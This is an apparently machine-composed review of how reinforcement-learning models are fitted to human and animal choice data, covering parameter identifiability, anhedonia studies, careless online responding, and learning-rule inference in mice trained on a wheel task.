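# Inferring learning rules and changing goals from animal and human choices

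## How a learning model is fitted to a sequence of choices

Psychologists and neuroscientists study learning largely by recording choices. A rat, mouse or person chooses among a few options over hundreds or thousands of trials, some choices bring a reward, and the experimenters record each choice and its outcome. To infer how the subject learns, researchers write down a learning rule, a formula for how a choice and its outcome change later behavior, and a second formula that turns what the subject has learned into choices. Together, the two formulas make up a learner model. Researchers fit the model by adjusting the numbers in both formulas until it accounts for the recorded choices as well as it can.

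Wilson and Collins (2019) mention two uses of learning models in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. Some studies compare the parameter values fitted to patients' choices with those fitted to healthy volunteers' choices. Others take a model's running estimate of what each option is worth and look for brain signals that rise and fall with it. That estimate could also be used for value inference, which means working out what a person or animal wants from what it does.

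A person who picks option A three times in a row may value A more than the alternative. They may instead remember that A was just rewarded, and be ready to drop it the first time it isn't. Or they may be repeating the choice out of habit, regardless of reward. The three choices alone fit all of these explanations, so telling them apart requires the outcomes and the choices that follow.

### Two kinds of data

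Much of the evidence comes from bandit tasks, in which the subject chooses repeatedly among options and has to learn how likely each one is to give a reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Wilson and Collins use a version with two machines and 1,000 trials, where one machine pays on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. In other versions the chances drift or reverse, so the subject has to keep tracking them. *Recommendations for Bayesian hierarchical model specifications for case-control studies in mental health* (2020) describes the bandit as one of the most used tasks in computational psychiatry, the field that applies such models to mental illness. Participants usually know from the start what the buttons do and are uncertain only about the payoffs.

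Some data sets instead follow subjects as they learn a task from scratch. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) describes how the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, collected the largest public data set of this kind. A mouse sits with its head held still in front of a screen. A striped patch appears on the left or the right, and the mouse has to turn a small steering wheel to bring it to the center. The mouse gets a drop of sugar water if it turns the wheel correctly, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait if it doesn't. Training starts with high-contrast patches and adds fainter ones as the mouse improves, including zero-contrast patches, which are invisible. The seven participating laboratories released about 5 million choices. Because the mice start without knowing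 how the patch, wheel and water are connected, the data cover both how they learn the task and how they perform it afterward.

### The basic learner model

The simplest widely used model for bandit tasks keeps one number for each option, the learned value or Q-value, which is a running estimate of how much reward the option brings. After each choice the value of the chosen option changes by a fraction of the surprise:

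Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward received, usually coded as 1 for a win and 0 for a miss. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error that the learner corrects on one trial. When α is near 0, the value changes slowly and averages over many past outcomes, while at α = 1 it equals the last outcome. The value of the unchosen option does not change.

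A second formula, the softmax, turns values into a policy, meaning the probability of each action. For two options it reads:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly a difference in value affects choice. If option A's value is 0.3 higher than option B's, a learner with β = 0 picks A half the time, one with β = 3 picks it 71% of the time, and one with β = 10 picks it 95% of the time. The model allows for choices of the lower-valued option but doesn't distinguish slips from deliberate exploration.

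A researcher who codes a win as 1 assumes that the outcome is worth having and worth the same to every subject. A learner's reward sensitivity is how much the outcome actually matters to it, and different combinations of reward sensitivity and learning rate can fit the same choices about equally well.

### One likelihood worked by hand

For example, a learner with α = 0.3 and β = 3 starts with both values at 0. It picks A and wins, picks A again and gets nothing, then picks B.

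| Trial | Q_A before | Q_B before | Choice | Probability of that choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | A | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | B | 0.35 | – |

The win on the first trial raises Q_A from 0 to 0.3. The miss on the second lowers it by 30%, to 0.21. A's value is still higher than B's, so the model gives the switch to B a probability of only 0.35. Multiplying the probabilities of the three choices gives about 0.12, the likelihood of the whole sequence under these settings.

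Fitting means searching for the α and β that make this product as large as possible. The values 0.3 and 3 fit this record poorly. A learner with β = 0, who flips a coin every time, does slightly better, with a likelihood of 0.125. With α = 1 and β = 3 the likelihood is about 0.24, and as β grows it approaches 0.25, the upper limit for this model. The best fit to these three trials is therefore a person who remembers only the last outcome and never errs, but three trials are too few to support that conclusion. Wilson and Collins point out that an estimate at the edge of its allowed range is often a sign that something has gone wrong.

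Real fits use hundreds or thousands of trials. The product of that many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so researchers add up their logarithms instead. They use an optimization routine to search for the best parameter values. The routine climbs to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest, so researchers usually restart it from many random points and keep the best result.

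The same calculation works for a rival model, the "choice kernel", which Wilson and Collins use to describe perseveration, the tendency to repeat past choices whatever their outcome. The model keeps a running record of how often the subject has recently picked each option. It updates this record with the same formula as the value learner, but replaces the reward with a 1 if the subject picked the option and a 0 if not. With the same settings of 0.3 and 3, the choice kernel gives the sequence A, A, B a likelihood of about 0.06, half that of the value learner. The difference comes entirely from the miss on trial 2, which lowers the learned value of A but does not weaken the habit of choosing it.

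If the person who picked A three times was rewarded every time, both formulas use a 1 on every trial, so the two models assign exactly the same probability to every choice. Fitting the models to this record cannot show whether the person valued A or was just repeating it. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs trials on which A is chosen but not rewarded.

### The logistic choice model

In the mouse task there are no two machines to compare. The right answer depends on where the patch is, so the model needs weights on what the animal sees. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, write the probability of a rightward choice as:

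P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_s·s + w_b)))

The stimulus s is the contrast of the patch, positive on the right and negative on the left. The weight w_s measures how strongly the stimulus drives the choice, and w_b is a bias toward one side regardless of the stimulus. The probability of a rightward turn follows the same curve as in the softmax, with the weighted sum w_s s + w_b in place of the difference in value. An untrained mouse with both weights at 0 turns right half the time. With w_s = 4 and w_b = 0.5, a mouse turns right 82% of the time when a patch of 25% contrast is on the right, and wrongly turns right 38% of the time when the same patch is on the left.

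Researchers can add further terms to the model. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues included the mouse's previous choice, weighted separately depending on whether it had earned a reward, and their model predicted about 81% of choices in the basic version of the task.

A logistic model with fixed weights describes a trained animal, but the weights must change over trials to describe an animal still in training. The learning rule is a formula for how the stimulus, choice and reward on each trial change the weights w_s and w_b. It can be a textbook formula with a few free parameters, as in Ashwood and colleagues' work, or a neural network can learn it from the data, as in Liu, Geadah and Pillow's *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025).

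### Inverse reinforcement learning

Learner models take the reward as known and ask how the subject learns from it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome or situation, from behavior that the analyst assumes to pursue it. In a typical version, the analyst assumes that the subject already knows how its environment works and chooses by something like a softmax over the long-run value of each action, then searches for the rewards that make the observed actions most probable. If the subject is in fact still learning, this analysis will tend to mistake the effects of inexperience for preferences. For example, if the subject is assumed to know both options already, the best estimate from the sequence A, A, B is a steady preference for A, chosen two times in three. But the learner in the worked example started with no preference, acquired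 one for A after a win, and lost part of it after a miss.

### Checking a fit

A model with more free parameters almost always fits the data better, even when the extra parameters capture only noise. The most direct protection against this is held-out prediction, in which the researcher fits the model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. The score is the held-out log-likelihood, and higher is better. Liu and colleagues fit their rules to one pool of mice and then predict the choices of other mice. This is a hard test because a rule that captured only the peculiarities of the training mice would predict the other mice poorly.

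Where holding out data is impractical, researchers penalize a model for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 times the best log-likelihood plus the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of trials, and the lowest score is best. At 1,000 trials, each parameter adds 6.9 points. A four-parameter model that combines value learning with habit therefore has to beat the two-parameter value learner by about 7 units of log-likelihood. The Akaike criterion, which Ashwood and colleagues use, adds 2 points per parameter regardless of the number of trials, so it is more likely than BIC to select a complicated model. The set of candidate models can be large. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, a study of people with damage to a region at the front of the brain, compared 13 models, which differed, among other things, in whether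 a participant had separate learning rates for rewards to themselves, to another person and to no one.

Parameter recovery tests the fitting procedure. The researcher simulates choices with known parameters, fits the model to them and checks whether the fitted parameters match the known ones. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the basic learner on their two-machine task. The match was fairly good when β was between 1 and 10 and worse outside that range. A very high β makes choices nearly deterministic, so values of 30 and 60 produce similar choices. In a second simulation, they gave the learner a preference for one side. A model without a term for that preference recovered both α and β much less well, even though the preference had nothing to do with learning.

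Some tasks cannot separate a model's parameters, however carefully the model is fitted. The 2022 study *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* used a task with deterministic outcomes, in which a change in learning rate could largely offset a change in softmax temperature. The study fixed the learning rate α at 0.06 for every participant and repeated the analysis with six other values to check whether the conclusions depended on that choice. This is a sensible solution, but it means the study cannot estimate any participant's learning rate.

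Simulation can also test whether model comparison identifies the right model. Wilson and Collins simulated data from five models and fitted all five to each data set. In the noisier of two settings, the combined value-and-habit model came out best on only 30% of the data sets it had generated. How much a comparison proves depends on which model it favors. When the combined model came out best, it had generated the data 97% of the time, compared with only 54% for the model of random responding.

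Most studies have many subjects and few trials from each, so fitting each subject alone gives noisy estimates. Hierarchical fitting reduces the noise by treating each subject's parameters as draws from a group distribution and estimating that distribution at the same time. The estimate for someone with 40 erratic trials ends up close to the group average, while the estimate for someone with clear data depends mostly on their own choices. *Impaired Adaptive Learning in Chronic Pain Contributes to Apathy*, a 2025 study, used hierarchical fitting for this reason. However, the estimates then depend on how the researcher defines the groups. If patients and controls share a single distribution, the fit pulls both toward a common mean and can shrink the difference the study is meant to measure.

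### The best model of a set can still be wrong

These checks cannot identify a model that nobody thought to include. Wilson and Collins point out that a comparison ranks only the candidates on the list, and infinitely many others are missing from it. Similarly, parameter recovery shows only that the procedure works when the model is true. Ashwood and colleagues' method splits each change in a mouse's weights into learning and random drift, but in simulations it got the split right only when they had chosen the correct learning rule. Liu and colleagues note that binary choices do not constrain the learning rule enough, so several versions can fit about equally well.

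Wilson and Collins retell an example from Palminteri and colleagues that shows how model comparison can mislead value inference. A simulated reward learner does a task in which the good option becomes the bad one partway through. The example compares two models of its choices, one that repeats past choices and one that stays after a win and switches after a loss. The repeating model fits better because a reward learner often repeats its choices. But this model ignores reward, and when run on the task by itself it never reverses its preference. An analyst who trusted the comparison would wrongly conclude that the learner was indifferent to reward.

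The opposite error, mistaking a habit for a strong preference, is just as possible. Suppose the basic learner, which has no term for habit, is fitted to someone who keeps pressing A because they pressed it before. It can produce long runs of A only through a high β, which amplifies whatever small lead A has in learned value.

Running the fitted model on the task and comparing its behavior with the subject's catches the first error quite easily. It is less certain to catch the second, because a sharp preference and a habit can produce similar runs of choices. Another safeguard is to measure learning without inferring it from choices. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* describes an estimation task designed to let researchers compute the learning rate on each trial directly. If a person predicts 50, sees 70 and next predicts 56, they have corrected 0.3 of the gap, so their learning rate on that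 trial is 0.3, and no softmax is needed to compute it.

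## Separating learning rate from reward sensitivity: theory, simulation and patient studies

To let people differ in how much a win counts for them, researchers add the reward sensitivity ρ to the basic learner's update:

Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

A win now pulls the learned value toward ρ instead of 1. Psychiatrists are particularly interested in ρ because one of the main symptoms of depression is anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure or respond to pleasant things. A depressed person who earns little in a bandit task may care less about winning (a low ρ) or may need more wins before their choices change (a low α). Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) argue in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* that the two problems probably have different causes and call for different treatments.

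### What choices cannot reveal even with unlimited data

The softmax multiplies the difference between two learned values by the inverse temperature β. If both values start at 0, doubling the reward sensitivity ρ doubles every learned value on every trial, and halving β cancels the change exactly. A learner with α = 0.3 and β = 3 who counts a win as 1 gives A a value of 0.3 after one win, and 3 × 0.3 is 0.9. A learner with the same α who counts a win as 2 but has β = 1.5 gives A a value of 0.6, and 1.5 × 0.6 is also 0.9. Both repeat the winning choice 71% of the time, and their choice probabilities stay equal on every later trial, so more trials would not distinguish them.

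Only the product of inverse temperature β and reward sensitivity ρ affects choice, so researchers have to fix one of the two. Many bandit studies set ρ to 1 and estimate β, whereas Huys and colleagues left β out and estimated ρ. A lower inverse temperature in patients and a lower reward sensitivity can therefore be the same result. Huys and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that in their task insensitivity to reward could be mistaken for too much exploration.

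Varying the size of the reward helps a little. If some wins pay 5 cents and others 10, the choices determine βρ for each amount, and so the ratio between the two. An experimenter could learn that someone values 10 cents 1.3 times as much as 5 cents, but not whether either amount matters much to them. Choice probabilities determine only the differences between action values, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so adding the same constant to the value of every action doesn't change the choices. Rewards are even more ambiguous in tasks where a choice also affects what is available later.

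### The partial trade-off between learning rate and reward sensitivity

The learning rate and the reward sensitivity affect choices differently, so enough data of the right kind can separate them. But their effects look similar early in learning. One example is a slow learner with high reward sensitivity (α = 0.2, ρ = 5) and a fast learner with lower reward sensitivity (α = 0.5, ρ = 2). Both start from 0, have β = 1, and get a reward every time they choose A. The value of B stays at 0.

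| Rewards so far | Q_A, slow learner | Q_A, fast learner | Chance of choosing A, slow | Chance of choosing A, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 1.75 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Many | 5 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The first reward raises the value by αρ, which is 1 for both learners, so the next choice gives no information about which learner made it. After two rewards, their chances of choosing A differ by only four percentage points. The value then levels off at a plateau that depends only on ρ. At that plateau, the fast learner still picks the worse option about once in eight choices, compared with about once in 150 for the slow learner.

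Choices at the plateau provide much more evidence than early ones. If the choices come from the slow learner, each choice made after exactly two rewards favors the correct parameters by about 0.006 units of log-likelihood on average, and each choice at the plateau by about 0.10. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would therefore take about 500 early choices or 30 plateau choices. A participant passes through the early stage only once each time they learn something new, so an experimenter who stops soon after learning begins has little chance of separating the two parameters.

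The plateau is informative only if it lies below the ceiling. A learner with a plateau of 10 errs about once in 22,000 choices, so a few hundred trials barely distinguish it from one with a plateau of 5. Occasional misses help distinguish learners. At the plateau, a single miss lowers the value of A by 1 for both learners, but the slow learner's chance of choosing A falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, while the fast learner's falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

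Wilson and Collins show that the effect of the learning rate, α, on performance depends on β. In simulations of their two-machine task, a higher learning rate reliably improved performance in the first ten trials only when β was low. When β was high, a high learning rate hurt performance late in the task because the learner reacted strongly to every unlucky outcome. Researchers therefore cannot use early learning speed as a measure of α, or final accuracy as a measure of β.

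### How well simulations recover the learning rate

Huys and colleagues expect that separating learning rate from reward sensitivity takes a lot of data, and in simulations the learning rate is often hard to recover. Researchers often measure recovery by the correlation between the true and fitted values. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would mean that the fitted learning rate accounts for only a quarter of the real variation between people.

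The errors are partly systematic. In a simulation in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), the average estimate of the learning rate was about the same for all true values above 0.5. It depended mostly on how noisy the simulated choices were, although the fit recovered the noise itself with negligible bias. A group of noisier participants could therefore appear to have a different learning rate when only their noise differs. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) tested tasks with drifting payoffs and a learner whose choices combined reward learning with a habit of repeating or avoiding past choices. When reward learning had a small weight, recovery of the learning rate could be poor even though the fitted model had the correct form and the noise was known.

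Poor parameter recovery increases the number of participants a study needs. According to *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability* (2019), detecting a correlation of 0.3 between learning rate and another variable takes 60% more subjects than a standard power calculation suggests, because fitting the model adds noise. For an 80% chance of detection, the standard calculation gives about 85 people, so the real requirement is about 136, which is more than many patient studies include.

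Reaction times can supply some of the missing information, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. The speed of a choice therefore reflects the size of the value difference, even when the choice itself is the obvious one. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* applied this idea to a task in which a first choice makes one of two second choices more likely, and only the second choice can earn a reward. It modeled each decision as evidence drifting toward one of two boundaries, at a rate that depended on the learned values. *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability* recovered learning rates substantially better, in both simulated and real data, when it fitted reaction times as well as choices. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive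 control and reinforcement learning* (2026) reanalyzed a data set in which models of choice alone had not revealed a lower learning rate in people with schizophrenia. The joint model of choices and reaction times did find one. It also predicted performance in a held-out test phase accurately, while the choice-only model overpredicted it.

The reward schedule also affects which parameters can be estimated. With deterministic outcomes, *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* had to fix the learning rate, as described above. Each remaining parameter was then recovered with a correlation above 0.99, which supports the estimates of those parameters but doesn't show that the learning rate could be recovered. Similarly, when every trial without a win is a loss, a model has little basis for distinguishing reward learning from punishment learning.

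The most useful recovery test for a clinical study simulates the kind of effect the study is looking for. *Depressive symptoms are associated with blunted reward learning in social contexts* (2019) simulated 100 data sets of 100 people for each parameter, with that parameter correlated with an invented depression score and the others varying at random. The fits found the correlation every time. They falsely attributed it to a different parameter in fewer than 10% of cases, except for the learning rate and softmax temperature in the "Private" condition, which was not the study's focus. If the study's main finding had been about learning rates in that condition, the recovery test would have undermined it.

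### What group priors do to the estimates

*Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (2023) found that methods that constrain the estimates, such as hierarchical fitting, made parameters easier to identify, but this doesn't show that the parameters are stable on retesting. In patient studies, the choice of prior also affects comparisons between groups.

Suppose fitted learning rates average 0.3 in patients and 0.4 in controls, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, and half of the variance within each group is noise. If the researcher assumes one distribution for everyone, the fit pulls each estimate about halfway toward the common mean of 0.35. The group means become 0.325 and 0.375, halving the difference. If the researcher gives each group its own distribution, the means stay at 0.3 and 0.4 but the standard deviation falls to 0.1. In an ordinary test on these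 estimates, the difference is then twice as large relative to the spread, even if the original difference arose by chance.

It is safer to compare a model that allows the groups to differ with one that does not than to test individual estimates fitted on the assumption that the groups differ. Priors can also be wrong in other ways. In the 2019 study of reaction times and choices, combining reaction times with priors gave the best parameter recovery in simulation. In real data, where the priors may have been wrong, they interfered with the improvement that reaction times would otherwise have produced.

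### Do people with anhedonia learn more slowly or care less about reward?

Huys and colleagues addressed this question by pooling six data sets, with 392 sessions from 313 participants, all doing the same kind of task. On each trial a face appeared without a mouth, and then a mouth flashed up for a tenth of a second. It was either 13 mm or 11.5 mm long, and participants pressed one key for long and another for short. Correct answers earned a reward 75% of the time for one length and only 30% of the time for the other, but the experimenters did not tell participants this. Over three blocks of 100 trials, healthy participants typically come to favor the key that is rewarded more often when they are unsure what they saw.

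A weaker preference for the more highly rewarded key might come from a lower learning rate (α) or lower reward sensitivity (ρ), and Huys and colleagues showed by simulation that either could produce roughly the same pattern across the three blocks. They therefore fitted learning models to every choice. The best model assumed that participants were often unsure which mouth they had seen and blended the learned values for both. It also had a parameter for how well people followed the instructions. This parameter correlated at 0.93 with accuracy, so it captured much of the difference between careful and sloppy participants that might otherwise have been attributed to ρ.

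Among the 255 participants with complete questionnaires, those with higher scores for anhedonic depression had lower reward sensitivity, ρ (p = 0.005 after correction for eight comparisons). No measure of anhedonia was related to the learning rate, α. However, the fitted ρ and α correlated at −0.41, partly because each can compensate for the other. To check whether this had distorted the result, Huys and colleagues generated 70 artificial copies of the whole data set from the fitted model and repeated the analysis on each. The median p-value for the link with anhedonia was 0.04 for ρ and 0.71 for α. The trade-off therefore does not seem to have moved an effect from one parameter to the other, but a median of 0.04 suggests that many exact repeats of the study would miss significance.

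The comparison of diagnostic groups was less clear. For people with current major depression and healthy controls, a model that let ρ differ between the groups was more than 20 times better supported than one that let α differ, but neither was more than 3 times better supported than a model with no group difference. Huys and colleagues reply that their criterion may penalize extra parameters too heavily, and that their main question was which parameter was more affected. For this task, the data support a larger effect on ρ than on α, but they are only weak evidence that the diagnosis changes either one. A single dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, seemed to lower the learning rate instead, but that result comes from one study of 24 people.

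Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, covered more studies and a broader set of diagnoses, with 27 articles and 3,085 participants, of whom 1,242 were patients. They first combined the published parameter values in the conventional way. Differences are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean lower values in patients.

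| Parameter | Articles reporting it | Conventional difference (95% interval) | Difference after simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 19 | −0.215 (−0.354 to −0.077) | 0.003 |
| Single learning rate | 9 | 0.196 (−0.044 to 0.437) | 0.041 |
| Learning rate for rewards | 14 | −0.152 (−0.310 to 0.006) | −0.021 |
| Learning rate for punishments | 14 | −0.037 (−0.306 to 0.232) | 0.107 |

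Only the inverse temperature (β) differed reliably in the conventional analysis. Because β and reward sensitivity (ρ) are interchangeable when the reward has a fixed size, this result is compatible with the lower reward sensitivity that Huys and colleagues found.

Pike and Robinson were not satisfied with this analysis because no parameter appeared in all 27 articles and the tasks and models varied. They therefore used each article's model and each participant's fitted values to simulate that person's choices on five standard tasks, then fitted the same set of models to all the simulated choices. The difference in inverse temperature almost vanished, and the main difference was now that patients learned faster from punishments. Pike and Robinson tentatively concluded that patients differ more in how they learn from outcomes than in how much they like or dislike them.

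That conclusion relies heavily on the simulated choices, which contain no information about the patients beyond the original estimates, so any confusion between parameters in the original fits carries over. Pike and Robinson acknowledge that their method recovered differences in sensitivity relatively poorly, which weakens the finding that there were none, and that the difference in inverse temperature was larger when they controlled for study quality. The published interval for the punishment learning rate, 0.107 to 0.108, is also far too narrow to describe uncertainty about 3,085 people, because the analysis treats millions of simulated data points as independent observations. The prior also mattered. With one estimation method, the test statistic for a group difference was 971 when all participants shared a prior and 10,590 when patients and controls had separate ones.

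The two meta-analyses may have reached different results because they studied different people. Huys and colleagues found their clearest effect for anhedonia, whereas Pike and Robinson pooled mood and anxiety disorders. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* (2023) raises another possibility, that some disorders affect how people adjust their learning rate rather than its average level. It cites a 2015 experiment by Browning and colleagues in which anxious people were less able to adjust their learning rate to how quickly the environment was changing.

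Newer studies have not settled the matter. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (2021) found that depressed participants with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate for rewards and a higher sensitivity to outcomes, the reverse of the pattern in Huys and colleagues' data. The link disappeared when the analysis included people without depression. The trade-off also makes it easy to produce a lower α and a higher ρ by accident, as in the step from the fast learner to the slow learner in the table above. An analysis that used no learning model did link anhedonia to reward learning among the depressed participants, so their choices probably did differ in some way, but it is much less certain which parameter was responsible.

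*Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations* (2026) used a model in which people also learn how changeable their environment is. People with more anhedonia started out expecting less change (p = 0.004), though the effect was small (about 4% of the variance). Fitting a constant learning rate to such people could make a belief about the task look like a fixed trait. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) found that people with more anhedonic traits performed no worse. *A core component of psychological therapy causes adaptive changes*, an online study, found very limited evidence that inverse temperature was related to anxiety or depression scores. It offers several explanations, including that publication bias and small clinical samples had inflated earlier effects, and that its own design was too weak to detect a real effect.

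Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, suggested that differences in choice variability might explain why findings on anhedonia conflict. Later evidence fits that suggestion reasonably well. Rewards seem to have somewhat less influence on the choices of some depressed people, but it is unclear how much of this comes from valuing rewards less and how much from noisier choices or slower learning.

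### Careless participants can create a link with symptoms

Many newer studies recruit hundreds of people online and correlate their fitted parameters with their answers to symptom questionnaires. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, show that participants who don't pay attention can produce correlations that are not real. Researchers have often assumed that such participants merely add noise, which a larger sample will average out.

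Most people report few psychiatric symptoms, so attentive answers cluster at the low end of the scale. People who answer at random score nearer the middle and appear ill. If they also press buttons at random in the task, their fitted β will be low, and symptoms will appear linked to poor learning across the sample. In a simulated example with 15% careless participants, symptom scores and task accuracy correlated at −0.31 when symptoms were rare and at −0.01 when they were common.

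Zorowitz and colleagues then tested 386 online participants, who filled in symptom questionnaires and did a task in which they had to learn which of three options paid most often. The questionnaires included items that almost no attentive person would endorse, of the same kind as a claim to have competed in the 1917 Summer Olympics. These items flagged 22% of participants, while chance-level performance in the task flagged only 7%. Participants flagged by the items averaged 10.7 on a depression scale, against 4.8 for the others. Excluding the flagged participants cut the share of the sample that met the clinical cutoff for hypomania from 13% to 4%, close to the rate in the general population.

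Before any exclusions, scores on the three most skewed symptom scales correlated with nearly every measure of behavior. These included β and the difference between learning from good and from bad surprises, the kind of quantity that matters in clinical theories. Excluding the 7% of participants who performed at chance changed little. Excluding the 22% flagged by the questionnaires removed many of the correlations, including all those with the depression scale. Removing the same number of people at random did not, so the smaller sample was not the reason. Larger samples reduce random error but not bias, so they made false positives more common except when very few participants were careless.

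The result partly replicated in a second sample of 393 people doing the two-stage task. Careless answers again produced false correlations, but this time screening on the task alone was enough to remove them. Depression itself might make people inattentive, in which case screening would exclude the most severely ill. Zorowitz and colleagues checked this in a small clinical sample, where patients with major depression failed the attention checks in 10 of 45 sessions and healthy controls in 6 of 20. These results give no sign that depression makes people fail the checks more often, but the sample is too small to rule it out, and other disorders might differ.

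Zorowitz and colleagues reviewed 49 recent online studies and found that about 80% screened for carelessness in the task, but only 39% did so in the questionnaires. The problem also occurs outside learning tasks. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, reanalyzed large online data sets and collected new ones. They concluded that careless answers and a habit of favoring one end of a rating scale may largely explain the reported links between psychiatric traits and people's confidence in their own decisions. Studies that compare diagnosed patients with controls still face the trade-offs between parameters, but they are less prone to these response errors because a clinician's interview does not depend on how carefully someone fills in an online form.

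### What a difference in one parameter supports

Suppose a study fixes β at 1 and finds a lower fitted ρ in patients. If the model predicts their choices well and careless responding is not the cause, the study supports the claim that past rewards influence patients' choices less. Concluding that patients value reward less also requires assuming that their choices are no noisier than controls' for other reasons. This assumption is easier to defend if the model also estimates general accuracy, as Huys and colleagues' model does, because participants whose choices are noisier in general should also follow the instructions less well.

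The finding does not show that the patients' learning rate is normal. Huys and colleagues warn that they may have lacked the statistical power to detect a link between anhedonia and learning rate. The recovery simulations add to this concern, because the learning rate is often hard to recover. To claim that one parameter differs and another does not, researchers need to compare the two directly and show with a recovery test that the task can tell them apart.

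A difference between groups is also a poor guide to any one person. If Pike and Robinson's difference of 0.107 standard deviations is right, and both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen patient has a higher punishment learning rate than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time. Pike and Robinson propose that therapists encourage patients to pause before changing their behavior after something bad happens, and that measuring each patient's balance of learning rates could help to set drug doses. Because the groups overlap so much, and the simulations suggest that learning rates are hard to estimate, setting doses for individual patients would need far better measurements than a short bandit task provides.

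Even a well-estimated ρ measures how much rewards influence choice, not how much someone enjoys them. Huys and colleagues associate ρ with wanting rather than liking, and cite several studies that found no relation between people's anhedonia scores and how pleasant they rated the taste of sugar water.

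## Learning rules inferred from mice and rats trained from scratch

Mice learn the International Brain Laboratory's wheel task from scratch, unlike the participants in most bandit studies. Neuroscientists call this de novo learning. Over weeks of training, the mice's choices change from guesses to nearly reliable answers. A record of that change should constrain a learning rule much better than a short session of a two-armed bandit task, and since 2020 several groups have tried to infer the rule from such records.

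### What the training records contain

Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues started 206 mice on the task, and 140 of them became proficient in its basic version. Those 140 needed 18 days and 10,800 trials on average. The fastest took about 1,000 trials and the slowest 43,000.

Two details of the training protocol affect how a fitted rule can be interpreted. After an error on an easy patch, the software was more likely to repeat the patch on the same side, which discourages mice from always turning the wheel one way. The reward for a correct choice also fell during training, from 3 to 1.5 microliters, as mice completed more trials per session.

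Other laboratories removed such interventions so that any change in behavior would come from the mouse. Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, did not introduce harder patches gradually or correct for side preferences. Some of their mice chose both sides equally from the beginning, while others preferred one. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, kept the task the same from the first day. Of their 40 mice, 30 reached an accuracy of at least 70%, and these mice learned in different ways.

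The wheel task is also strange for a mouse. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, points out that mice learn a labyrinth route with many turns after about ten rewards, but need about 10,000 trials to reach 85% correct on the wheel task, which pairs two stimuli with two responses. One explanation he considers is that a link between a patch on a screen and a wheel is so implausible to a mouse that the animal needs far more evidence to accept it. If so, a rule inferred from the wheel task may describe how mice learn arbitrary laboratory associations and not how they learn where food is.

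### Tracking the weights without a learning rule

The logistic choice model gives a mouse a stimulus weight and a bias weight. PsyTrack, a method that Roy, Bak and colleagues developed before any of the learning-rule studies, lets both weights drift from trial to trial:

w(next trial) = w(this trial) + noise

The noise is drawn from a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation σ that is fitted separately for each weight. If σ is 0.02, a weight typically moves by about 0.2 over 100 trials and by about 1 over 2,500 trials. A σ near 0 keeps the weight almost constant, while a large σ makes it change with every streak of left or right turns.

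The weights can't be observed directly, so the method estimates them from the mouse's choices. For a given σ, it finds the path of weights over the whole record that best balances making those choices probable against keeping the weights from jumping more than σ allows. The estimate for trial 3,000 therefore uses choices made after that trial as well as before it. An outer search then picks the values of σ that make the choices most probable overall.

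PsyTrack is purely descriptive. Its formula leaves out trial outcomes, so a rising stimulus weight shows that the mouse came to rely more on the patch but not why. The method is still useful for evaluating proposed learning rules, which should explain at least some of the weight changes that PsyTrack treats as random.

### Splitting each change into learning and noise

Ashwood and colleagues kept the noise and added a second term, so that each change in a weight is the sum of a learning step and a random step. The learning step comes from REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 for training artificial neural networks. For each weight it is:

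learning step = α · r · ε · (1 − p) · x

The reward r is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error. The sign ε is +1 if the mouse turned right and −1 if it turned left. The mouse's policy gave probability p to the choice it made. The input x is what the weight multiplies, which is the signed contrast for the stimulus weight and 1 for the bias. After a rewarded choice, the step makes the same choice more likely the next time a similar patch appears. The step is larger when the choice was improbable, and an error causes no learning.

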